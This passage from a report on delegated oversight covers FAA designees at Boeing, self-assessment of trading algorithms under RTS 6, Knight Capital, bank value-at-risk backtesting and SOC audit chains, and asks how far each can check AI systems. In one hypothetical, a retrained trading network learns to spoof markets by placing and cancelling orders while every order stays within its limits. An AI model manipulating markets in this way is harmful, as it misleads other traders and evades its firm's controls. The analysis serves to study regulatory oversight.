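This arrangement worked as a rough experiment. Aircraft that leave the same factory in alternate weeks should be much alike, so if Boeing's staff were more lenient than the FAA's, their findings should have differed. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had also gradually raised the monthly production limit for the MAX from 38 to 47.

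The comparison is better evidence than regulators usually have about designees, though the FAA's announcement gives no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the agency was comparing their findings with its own, and may have taken extra care. The comparison covers only checks on finished aircraft, so it cannot show whether Boeing's engineers are impartial when they assess a design. An airworthiness inspector checks whether an aircraft matches its approved design, and a MAX with the original MCAS would have passed that check.

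The FAA has continued to certify new versions of the MAX. Boeing (2026) announced approval of the largest, the 737-10, after nearly 1,000 test flights. The 737-10 has an enhanced system for measuring the angle of attack. Faulty readings of that angle set off MCAS.

### The knowledge that delegation needs

The reforms help the regulator learn what the manufacturer knows. Protection from pressure makes it safer for a designee to raise a doubt, and having more engineers gives the FAA time to consider it. This depends on somebody at the manufacturer understanding the system.

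Boeing's engineers had that understanding only in parts. They knew how fast MCAS moved the stabiliser and why they had extended it to low speeds. But the review team found that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, including its effects on the rest of the aircraft and on the crew. Once the crashes forced engineers to combine what they knew, they could trace the danger to particular features, such as the single sensor and the repeated commands, and change them.

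If a manufacturer replaced MCAS with a large neural network, an honest designee with 20 years' experience and direct access to the FAA might still be unable to explain why the network had pushed the nose down on a particular flight.

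## Trading firms that assess their own algorithms

Designees at an aircraft manufacturer act on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator can take a decision back from them. European trading firms have more freedom, because no regulator certifies a trading algorithm before it reaches the market. The firm itself tests, authorises and monitors the algorithm, and reports once a year on its own compliance with the rules.

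In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, writes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets, requires firms that trade this way to have effective systems and risk controls. A technical standard called RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), sets out the details. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

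### What the firm has to do

| When | What RTS 6 requires | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tests, away from live trading, that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorder and copes with a stressed market | The firm; a person chosen by senior management then authorises use |
| At launch | Preset limits on the number of shares or other instruments, orders, positions and exchanges | The firm |
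| Before each order | Automatic blocks on orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and on excessive messages | Software, within limits that the firm sets |
| During trading | Monitoring for disorder, with alerts within five seconds | The trader in charge and an independent risk control team |
| In an emergency | A kill switch that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders | Staff with access to the switch |
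| By the next day | Alerts about possible market manipulation | Surveillance staff, who report to compliance |
| Every year | Stress tests at twice the peak volume of the last six months, and a self-assessment | The firm, with risk management writing the report |

The self-assessment ends in a validation report. Under Article 9, as the European Commission adopted it, the firm's risk managers draft the report with help from technical staff. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, audit it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies found. ESMA expects the assessors to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether the firm complies with each one and give reasons.

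All these people work for the firm. Article 9 does not require an outside auditor. Nor does it require the firm to send the report to its regulator, which must ask to see it. A draft of the standard, *RTS 6* (2015), called self-assessment "one of the cornerstones" of supervision. The final text omits the phrase, but regulators still start with these reports when they examine a firm's algorithms.

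### Compliance staff with a general understanding

According to the introduction to RTS 6, the self-assessment should give a firm "a full understanding" of its algorithms, whether it wrote them or bought them. Article 2 requires less of compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law. They need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Under Article 3, they must also have enough authority to challenge those responsible when an algorithm causes disorder or raises suspicion of market abuse.

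Under Article 2, therefore, the person with the authority to object to an algorithm may be unable to judge it. A compliance officer who suspects that an algorithm is manipulating prices has to ask the people who built it, whose pay may depend on its profits. The FAA is in a similar position with a manufacturer's engineers, but in a trading firm the skills gap is between two departments of the same company. The regulator, in turn, may hear from compliance staff only what the developers have told them.

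This division of labour can work well for a program with written rules. If a developer explains that the algorithm sells whenever a share falls 2% below its hourly average, a compliance officer can ask, without reading any code, what happens when several of the firm's algorithms sell at the same time. But someone has to be able to answer, and with a large neural network even the developers may not be able to. An officer who knows only that such an algorithm predicts the next few seconds of price movement and trades on the prediction might be credited with a general understanding of it, even though nobody at the firm understands it much better.

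ESMA's 2026 briefing raises the standard by inferring from Article 2 that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and making the firm responsible for explaining how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a guide to the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, interprets this as extending the obligation to the influence of AI. But the briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted when announcing it, and it contains no test of whether an explanation is good enough.

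### A learning algorithm's first year

Suppose a firm in Amsterdam builds an algorithm that offers to buy and sell 40 stocks all day and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. A neural network predicts each stock's price ten seconds ahead, and the algorithm adjusts its offers to match. Every weekend, the developers retrain the network on the latest trades.

In January the firm replays recorded trading days through the algorithm, including some from past crashes, and checks that it communicates correctly with the stock exchange. The head of trading, whom senior management has chosen for the task, authorises the algorithm. For the first few weeks it may trade shares in only five companies, with no order above €20,000 and no total position above €200,000. The algorithm does well, so the firm raises the limits.

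One day in May, share prices fall sharply. The network's training data included few days like it, and the algorithm starts buying the same share repeatedly. After 50 purchases, an automatic throttle disables it. The trader and the risk team, who received alerts within five seconds, use the kill switch to cancel its remaining orders. The firm loses a little money, but nobody has had to work out why the network's output led to the purchases.

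Meanwhile, the weekly retraining continues. Under the firm's policy, a change is material, and requires a full test, if it alters more than 5% of the algorithm's orders on a standard set of recorded days. Each retraining alters about 2%, so the firm never repeats the full test. If a random 2% of orders change each time, the proportion that have never changed after 40 weekends is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The other 55% have changed at least once since anyone tested the whole algorithm.

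ESMA tells firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and it lists retraining among the changes after which they should consider testing again. A simple remedy is to compare each new version with the last fully tested one instead of the previous week's. If the algorithm changes by 2% a week, it would then cross the 5% threshold at the third retraining.

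In December the firm runs its stress tests. Its busiest day since June brought 4 million messages, so it tests its systems with 8 million. The bad day in May brought 9 million, but that was more than six months ago and no longer counts. The volume tests also check only whether the computers can keep up with the messages, not whether the system makes terrible trades.

The risk managers then write in the validation report that the firm tested the algorithm before use, that the throttle and kill switch worked in May, and that there have been no changes the firm defines as material. Internal auditors find records to support each statement, and senior management approves the report. Article 9 requires the firm to validate its algorithms as well as its procedures, so a diligent risk manager would also repeat January's tests on December's version rather than rely on the January results.

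By this time, the network may have learned that other traders raise their prices when it places several large offers to buy and cancels them moments later. Placing orders to mislead others and then cancelling them is a form of manipulation called spoofing. Each order is within the firm's limits, so nothing blocks it. The surveillance software may or may not detect the pattern by the next day.

### What supervisors found

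For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested data and held meetings.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Their self-assessments were better than those in a 2018 review, and some firms had asked external auditors to check them, who often recommended improvements. But some firms had ignored whole parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing or the training of compliance staff. At some, compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how algorithms traded, though they might still have the general understanding that Article 2 requires.

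Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. Some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly when they reviewed completed trades than when they tested an algorithm.

The FCA attributes these weaknesses to "some" firms without giving numbers, so they may have affected two firms or seven. Still, every firm had the controls that are easiest to check, while several of the weaknesses concerned knowledge of the algorithms themselves. After finding gaps in what firms said about themselves, the FCA gave all the firms feedback and asked some for further statements, attesting that they would make progress. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, gives the number of firms asked for attestations as two.

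ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, after a flash crash (a sudden plunge in share prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but they set and managed them differently, and not always robustly. In its briefing, ESMA therefore insists on "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override alone or evade by splitting a large order. If a trader can dismiss a warning and send the order anyway, ESMA does not count it as a hard block.

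Under the briefing, a firm that uses a bought-in algorithm remains fully responsible for it, must adequately understand its design and testing, and must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. But ESMA accepts that the firm may lack direct control over the algorithm. In that case, if the firm cannot meet a technical requirement any other way, it can rely on a contract in which the vendor promises that the algorithm complies. Since the firm remains liable, it has a reason to choose a careful vendor, but compliance staff cannot learn from the vendor's promise how the algorithm trades.

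RTS 6 does not mention AI, but it remains the main check on AI trading in the EU because the AI Act does not currently class such trading as high-risk. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request validation reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. It expects algorithms to be explainable and auditable, and wants firms to apply a consistent definition of a material change.

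The AFM also reduced what firms must report between assessments. Firms now have to notify the regulator only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch exchange, or start or stop giving clients direct electronic access to markets. Unless the AFM asked for the Amsterdam firm's validation report, the firm could retrain its network 40 times without telling the regulator.

### Knight Capital and its chief executive's certificate

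Under the US market access rule, which took effect in 2011, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The broker must review those controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted to make senior managers responsible for checking that the controls work.

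The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the history. Knight's software for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones included a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted how many shares it had traded for each customer. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

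Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server started to fill the same orders repeatedly. Engineers tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

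Knight's programmers could have read and understood all of this code, but a much simpler check would have limited the damage. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. In its briefing, ESMA now tells European firms to apply volume or value limits to the original order as well as to its pieces, and to check the running total, so that a looping algorithm cannot keep trading.

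Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the loss. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied, so the SEC found it defective. The SEC also found that the wording was a drafting error, and that the chief executive had not noticed it and believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and they also believed the controls complied.

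If the certificate had used the correct wording, it would have been false, and the chief executive would probably have signed it anyway. In the reviews supporting it, staff had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the order-splitting software malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and the chief executive knew before signing that staff were still revising it.

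Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was nearly 40 times larger, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason to get its controls right than any likely fine would. That incentive did not prevent the loss because nobody at the firm had recognised the danger.

### Limits on orders and promises about markets

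A price limit works equally well on a neural network, on Knight's old code and on a program that places orders at random, because it compares a number in the order with a number the firm has set. An inspector can check the limit in a test system by submitting an order that exceeds it and seeing whether the order goes through. Limits on positions also cap the losses from decisions that nobody can explain. If an algorithm may hold at most €2 million of shares and their price falls by 10%, the firm loses at most €200,000 on them.

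The firm still has to choose sensible limits and apply them to its orders, and someone has to decide when to use the kill switch. The switch cancels only orders that have not yet gone through, so the firm keeps everything it has already bought. Using it can also harm other traders, who may struggle to find anyone to trade with if a firm that makes many of the offers in a share suddenly withdraws. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder, but whether they can do so depends partly on market conditions at the time.

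Firms must also ensure that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly trading, and monitor them for manipulation. They cannot meet these duties just by limiting individual orders, since spoofing can consist of orders that are each acceptable on their own. If programmers wrote the strategy, a reviewer can look for instructions to place orders and then cancel them, but a trained network may contain no such instructions.

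Spoofing works by making other traders react, so replaying recorded trading days is a poor test for it, because the recorded traders cannot react to the algorithm's offers. A firm could build a simulation in which traders do react, but its realism would depend on how well the designers understood real traders. The firm can also turn part of its promise into a limit, such as a cap on the share of large orders that an algorithm may cancel within a second. Setting a limit doesn't require anyone to explain the network, but it stops only a kind of manipulation that somebody has already thought of.

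A firm will find it even harder to show that its algorithm will not destabilise a market, because that depends on what other firms' algorithms do. Suppose ten firms train networks on the same price data, and all ten networks respond to a sharp fall by selling. Their sales push the price down further, which may cause them to sell again. Every position could be within its limit, and each firm could truthfully report that its controls had worked. Someone would have to study the ten algorithms together to find the danger in advance, but each firm's self-assessment covers only its own algorithm.

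## Bank risk models scored against later losses

A bank's risk model is easier to check than a trading firm's self-assessment, which describes the firm's controls but may not show whether its algorithm trades well. Every day the model forecasts how much the bank could lose, and a day later the bank knows how much it did lose. Supervisors can compare the two figures without knowing how the model works. Since the late 1990s, they have let banks use models that pass this comparison to calculate their own capital requirements.

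Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders instead of depositors and lenders. A bank with assets of €100 and debts of €95 has capital of €5, so it can lose €5 before it owes more than it owns. Supervisors set a minimum level of capital that rises with the bank's risks. Banks tend to regard shareholders' money as expensive, so a bank gains from a model that produces low risk estimates.

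### Why supervisors use the banks' own models

Supervisors could avoid this conflict of interest by writing one formula for all banks, such as a charge of 8% on every bond. But a bank that holds €100 million of bonds and a contract that pays out whenever those bonds fall in value would then face the same charge as a bank that holds only the bonds, despite carrying much less risk. A large bank has many thousands of positions that partly offset one another, and by the 1990s many banks had built models to estimate their combined risk.

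The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards for national supervisors to apply, decided to use banks' risk models. Its 1996 *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* describes a system that "relies heavily on the efforts of banks themselves".

The models calculate value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If its one-day value at risk is €10 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in 100. The figure does not measure how much more. A bank that sold a kind of insurance that costs it €500 million on one day in 200 and nothing on the others would have a 99% value at risk of zero.

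Partly for this reason, the capital requirement now depends on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the insurance seller it would be €100 million, because the €500 million loss occurs on a fifth of those days. Supervisors still test the models on value at risk, a test that requires only counting bad days.

### Counting the bad days

The test is called backtesting. If a day's loss is larger than the value at risk the model gave for that day, the supervisor counts an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a model that really covers 99% of days should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

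C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The chance of no exceptions is 8.1%, and the chance of exactly five is 6.7%.

The bank must count exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. Both calculations leave out fees because steady fee income could hide trading losses the model did not predict. A day with missing figures counts as an exception.

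The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts backtesting results into three zones and sets a multiplier for the capital requirement in each. The Committee originally called the middle zone yellow and now calls it amber.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase in requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
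| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

In 1996, a bank in the middle zone could avoid an increase in its multiplier by showing that its model was sound, because the Committee did not want to punish bad luck. Under the current text, the supervisor will impose an increase. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model.

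### What one year can show

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each result for models of different quality. The following table is calculated from those probabilities.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
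| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model leaves the green zone in about one year out of nine. A 98% model, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 models, half of them sound and half 98% models. After a year, about 67 would be in the green zone, and 22 of those would be 98% models. Even a year with no exceptions does not quite establish 99% coverage, because by the rule of three the true exception rate could still be 1.2%.

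More data would make the test more reliable. If a supervisor allowed 15 exceptions over four years, a sound model would exceed that limit about 5% of the time, and a model with only 98% coverage would stay within it about 15% of the time. But the bank's positions, its model and the markets may all have changed by then. The Committee acknowledged in 1996 that no single cut-off would reliably separate good models from bad ones, but it still preferred a clear test to judgement alone.

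If daily results follow a bell curve, the correct value at risk, which has 99% coverage, is about 14% higher than the figure from a model with 98% coverage. The Committee had this calculation in mind when it chose the 13% increase in the multiplier for five exceptions, since five bad days in 250 imply 98% coverage. But a 98% model often has fewer than five exceptions, so the bank avoids that increase. Averaged over many years, the multiplier for a 98% model would be about 1.66, compared with 1.53 for a sound model. If the model understates every loss by the same proportion, about 12%, the bank's requirement would still be about 4% lower on average than with a sound model. The penalties therefore remove most, but not all, of the incentive to understate risk for a bank that expects no other consequences.

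These calculations also assume that bad days are independent, but in real markets they tend to cluster. A poor model may have no exceptions in a calm year. When markets change suddenly, it may have ten within weeks, all for the same reason, and by then the bank is already losing money.

Supervisors also test each trading desk separately. A desk must switch to the standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is loose enough that a model that covered only 95% of days instead of 99% would stay within it about half the time. Another test compares the profits the risk model calculates with those from the systems the traders use. If the two differ too much, the risk model has probably left out something that affects the desk's results.

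### Approved models that disagreed

A supervisor can also give several banks the same portfolio and compare their answers. The Basel Committee did this with invented trading portfolios and published the results in January 2013. For one diversified portfolio, the highest answer implied more than twice as much capital as the lowest. Some of the gap arose because national supervisors had set different multipliers, but much of it came from the banks' modelling choices. In a second exercise later that year, the banks disagreed more as the positions became more complex.

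The Committee also compared how 32 large banking groups assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee estimated that these differences might have led a bank with a capital ratio of 10% to report between 8% and 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range. It attributed up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for ordinary lending to real differences in what banks held. The exercises showed that some approved models had to be wrong, but not which ones, or whether any bank had chosen its assumptions to hold less capital.

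JPMorgan Chase showed in 2012 how a bank can change a risk model to suit itself. In January, trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, pushed the whole bank over its internal limit on value at risk. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new model for the office, whose value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had hardly changed.

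The bank's task force reported in 2013 that staff had run the new model in a series of spreadsheets, copying figures between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was. The task force also found signs that model reviewers had hurried under pressure and overlooked flaws. The bank went back to the old model in May, and the trades lost more than $6 billion.

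Backtesting can catch a 99% value at risk that is half the correct figure, but slowly. If the bank's results follow a bell curve, it should expect an exception on about 12% of days, so the tenth would come after roughly 80 trading days, or nearly four months. The bank-wide test might take longer to reveal an error in one office's model, because profits elsewhere can offset that office's losses.

### The capital floor and the leverage ratio

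The capital floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, is one defence that works even if supervisors cannot tell a good model from a bad one. A bank calculates its total risk with its own models and again with the supervisors' standard formulas, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard result. If the formulas imply €10 billion of capital and the models imply €6 billion, the bank needs €7.25 billion. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes how the EU, Britain and the United States have diverged in implementing the 2017 package, including the floor.

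The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a favourable model, but it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose risks really are low. How well it protects depositors depends on how accurately the standard formulas measure risk.

The leverage ratio ignores differences in risk. A bank's capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, which are roughly its assets plus certain commitments. A bank with exposures of €1 trillion needs at least €30 billion of capital, whatever its risk models estimate.

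Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued for relying more on simple rules like this in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech written with Vasileios Madouros. He pointed out that the first Basel agreement ran to 30 pages and the third to 616, and that a large bank's models could contain millions of parameters. Banks have to estimate these from limited historical data. A model with many parameters can match past data closely by fitting random variation, and then predict badly. Haldane and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks just before the 2008 financial crisis, the leverage ratio was better than the risk-based ratio at identifying those that later failed.

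This evidence on the leverage ratio came from a single crisis. Most of the banks had not faced a leverage limit beforehand, so they had little reason to manipulate the ratio. Once the ratio becomes a binding rule, a bank can satisfy it while taking more risk. For example, a bank with €3 billion of capital and €100 billion of safe government bonds could sell the bonds and lend the money to property speculators, and its leverage ratio would still be 3%. The first Basel agreement had a similar weakness. It required the same capital for loans to strong and weak companies, which encouraged banks to move the safer loans off their books and keep the riskier ones.

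In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017), a European Central Bank working paper, Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang found that EU banks constrained by a leverage ratio took somewhat more risk, but that the benefit of the extra capital outweighed it. This supports using a leverage ratio alongside risk-based capital requirements, since the leverage ratio may constrain a bank that understates its risks, while a bank that fills its balance sheet with risky loans should face a higher risk-based requirement.

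### US guidance on checking the models

Banks also use models to price loans, detect fraud and plan for recessions. In the United States, supervisors have relied on banks to check these models themselves. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

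The agencies said that the people who validated a model should generally not be those who built or used it, and should have no stake in the outcome. Validators needed explicit authority to challenge the developers. They were expected to examine the theory and data behind the model, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. The agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and reject any model whose faults they could not fix. Nine months before JPMorgan approved its spreadsheet model, the agencies also warned that users seldom question a model whose errors favour them, and that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to error.

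In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and still calls for "sufficient independence", but gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' place in the organisation. It drops the annual review, and the timing now depends on the model. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators may instead compare the model with others or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the output.

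The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. This spares banks paperwork on unimportant models, but an examiner who finds developers approving their own work now has less basis for objecting before a problem occurs.

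The new guidance covers a neural network that estimates whether a borrower will repay. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose their own controls for these systems. Bodkin and colleagues remark that the systems fall outside even the most mature discipline for managing model risk. In April the agencies also said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

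The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, including ordinary systems.) The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the harm a system could do instead of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework treats some principles of model risk management as useful for these systems, and lets banks adjust how independent and how frequent checks are when models change often or give different answers to the same question.

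Examiners will find it harder to backtest a chatbot than a value-at-risk model. A value-at-risk model produces one number a day, and the bank's accounts show whether that day's loss exceeded it. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their mortgages first has to decide what counts as a bad answer, then pay someone to look for bad answers among thousands of conversations.

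## Auditors who rely on other auditors' reports

A bank can score its own risk model because it records both the forecasts and the losses that follow, but a company has less evidence about a system that belongs to a supplier. Suppose a furniture wholesaler rents a program that reads incoming invoices and pays them. The wholesaler's accounts depend on that program, so its auditor needs to know whether the program works. But the program runs on someone else's computers, and the supplier has hundreds of other customers and does not want all their auditors inspecting it.

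Accountants have narrowed this access gap with shared reports. A supplier hires one auditor to examine its procedures and gives the report to all its customers and their auditors. Without such reports, every customer would have to audit each of its suppliers. If 1,000 companies used the same 50 suppliers, that would take 50,000 examinations a year instead of 50. Admitting thousands of visiting auditors would also make a data centre less secure.

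The drawback is that the wholesaler's auditor has to rely on another auditor's report, and that auditor may have relied on a third's.

### What the reports contain

In the United States, auditors write these reports under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, which calls them System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment.

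A SOC 1 report covers the controls at a supplier that could affect its customers' financial statements. Auditors elsewhere write similar reports under an international standard, ISAE 3402. A SOC 2 report is about how a supplier looks after information, and its main readers are customers' security and purchasing staff. It can cover five subjects, which Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. (Processing integrity means that the system does its work completely and accurately.)

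The supplier has a lot of influence over the report's contents. Its managers write the description of the system and sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls suitable. For SOC 1, they also choose the objectives that the controls should meet, such as that the program pays each invoice only once. For SOC 2, the AICPA sets the criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides which other subjects to add. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the description is accurate and the controls are good enough to meet those objectives or criteria.

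A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. If the control is a lock on a door, an auditor writing a type 1 report checks that the door has a suitable lock. For a type 2 report, the auditor also looks for evidence that staff kept the door locked.

In a Type 2 audit, the auditor usually tests samples. Suppose the supplier changed its program 400 times in a year, and the auditor picks 25 changes and finds that someone other than the programmer approved each one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to about 11% of all the changes could still have gone in without approval. The auditor can also give a favourable opinion despite a few failures. The report lists the tests and any failures, but a customer who sees only a SOC 2 badge on the supplier's website doesn't learn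 what was tested or what failed.

### One invoice and four companies

The wholesaler's program runs on a cloud host's computers. It sends each invoice to a fourth company's AI model to be read. All four companies have favourable reports from their auditors.

| Company | Report | What the auditor examined | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Audit of the accounts to 31 December | Accounts, staff approvals, payment records | The inside of the program |
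| Software supplier | SOC 1, type 2, to 30 September | Changes to the program, and whether it pays each invoice once | The cloud host, the model provider, and checks that customers should make |
| Cloud host | SOC 2, type 2 | Data centre security, backups, access by the host's own staff | How the software supplier sets its passwords and encryption |
| Model provider | SOC 2, type 2, on security and confidentiality | Who can see customers' invoices | Whether the model reads them correctly |

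In November the model misreads a credit note as a bill. The furniture maker that issued it owes the wholesaler $8,000 for damaged chairs, but the program pays the maker $8,000 instead. The wholesaler is $16,000 worse off than it should be.

The software supplier's report does not cover this mistake because the supplier "carved out" the model provider, meaning that the supplier's auditor assumed this subcontractor's controls work and did not test them. The supplier could have asked its auditor to examine the subcontractors too, but a large cloud host or model provider has little reason to let one customer's auditor test its controls. The reader therefore has to get the subcontractors' own reports. The model provider's report does not cover the mistake either, because the provider left processing integrity out of the report's scope.

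The software supplier's report also lists controls that customers must carry out themselves. One is to compare each payment with the original order, which would have caught the credit note. A clerk at the wholesaler did this until leaving in August. The supplier's auditor had no duty to check what happens at the wholesaler. The wholesaler's own auditor should have read the list and checked whether anyone still made the comparison. Auditing standards require this check where the control matters to the accounts.

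Another problem is that the supplier's report ends on 30 September and the wholesaler's financial year ends on 31 December, so no report covers the program in the last three months. Suppliers usually fill this gap with a "bridge letter" stating that their controls have not changed significantly. The supplier's managers sign the letter, and no auditor tests it.

A careful reader could find all these gaps in the reports. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that buyers who see a SOC 2 badge probably don't ask for the full 80-page report, don't read it if they get it, and couldn't judge the controls if they did. This is one commentator's impression, but purchasing departments have an obvious reason to behave this way, because they need a report on file before they can sign the contract and reading it can only delay them.

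### How much assurance survives

Suppose each of the four reports is right about what it covers 95% of the time. The figure is only an illustration. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four reports are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one in five such chains would therefore contain at least one wrong report. Even this figure understates the risk that the wholesaler's payments are wrong, because a mistake like the one with the credit note can happen when all four reports are right.

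The errors are unlikely to be independent. The same audit firm may have written two of the reports, or none of the auditors may know how to test an AI model. Shared weaknesses make errors coincide, which slightly raises the chance that all four of the wholesaler's reports are right. That chance would be 95% if the reports were always wrong together and 80% if they were never wrong together. But thousands of companies may use the same cloud host, and a wrong report on it misleads all of them.

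Dependence does far more damage when several reviewers are supposed to check the same thing. Three reviewers who each miss a serious flaw 5% of the time will all miss it once in 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if the second and third accept the first's conclusion.

### Three reviews of one Microsoft cloud

US government agencies used to vet each cloud service separately. In 2011 the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to do the work once for all of them. The process has three layers of review. First, the cloud company hires and pays an assessor that FedRAMP has approved. An agency that wants the service can then do its own review, and FedRAMP's staff examine the evidence last.

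In 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on Microsoft's bid for authorisation of GCC High, its cloud for sensitive government data. The reporters used internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

An assessor and the Justice Department had both found Microsoft's GCC High acceptable by early 2020. When the evidence reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and how the company encrypts it on the way. They agreed to start with email alone. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. According to a former reviewer, two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they too had found it difficult or impossible to get the information they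 needed.

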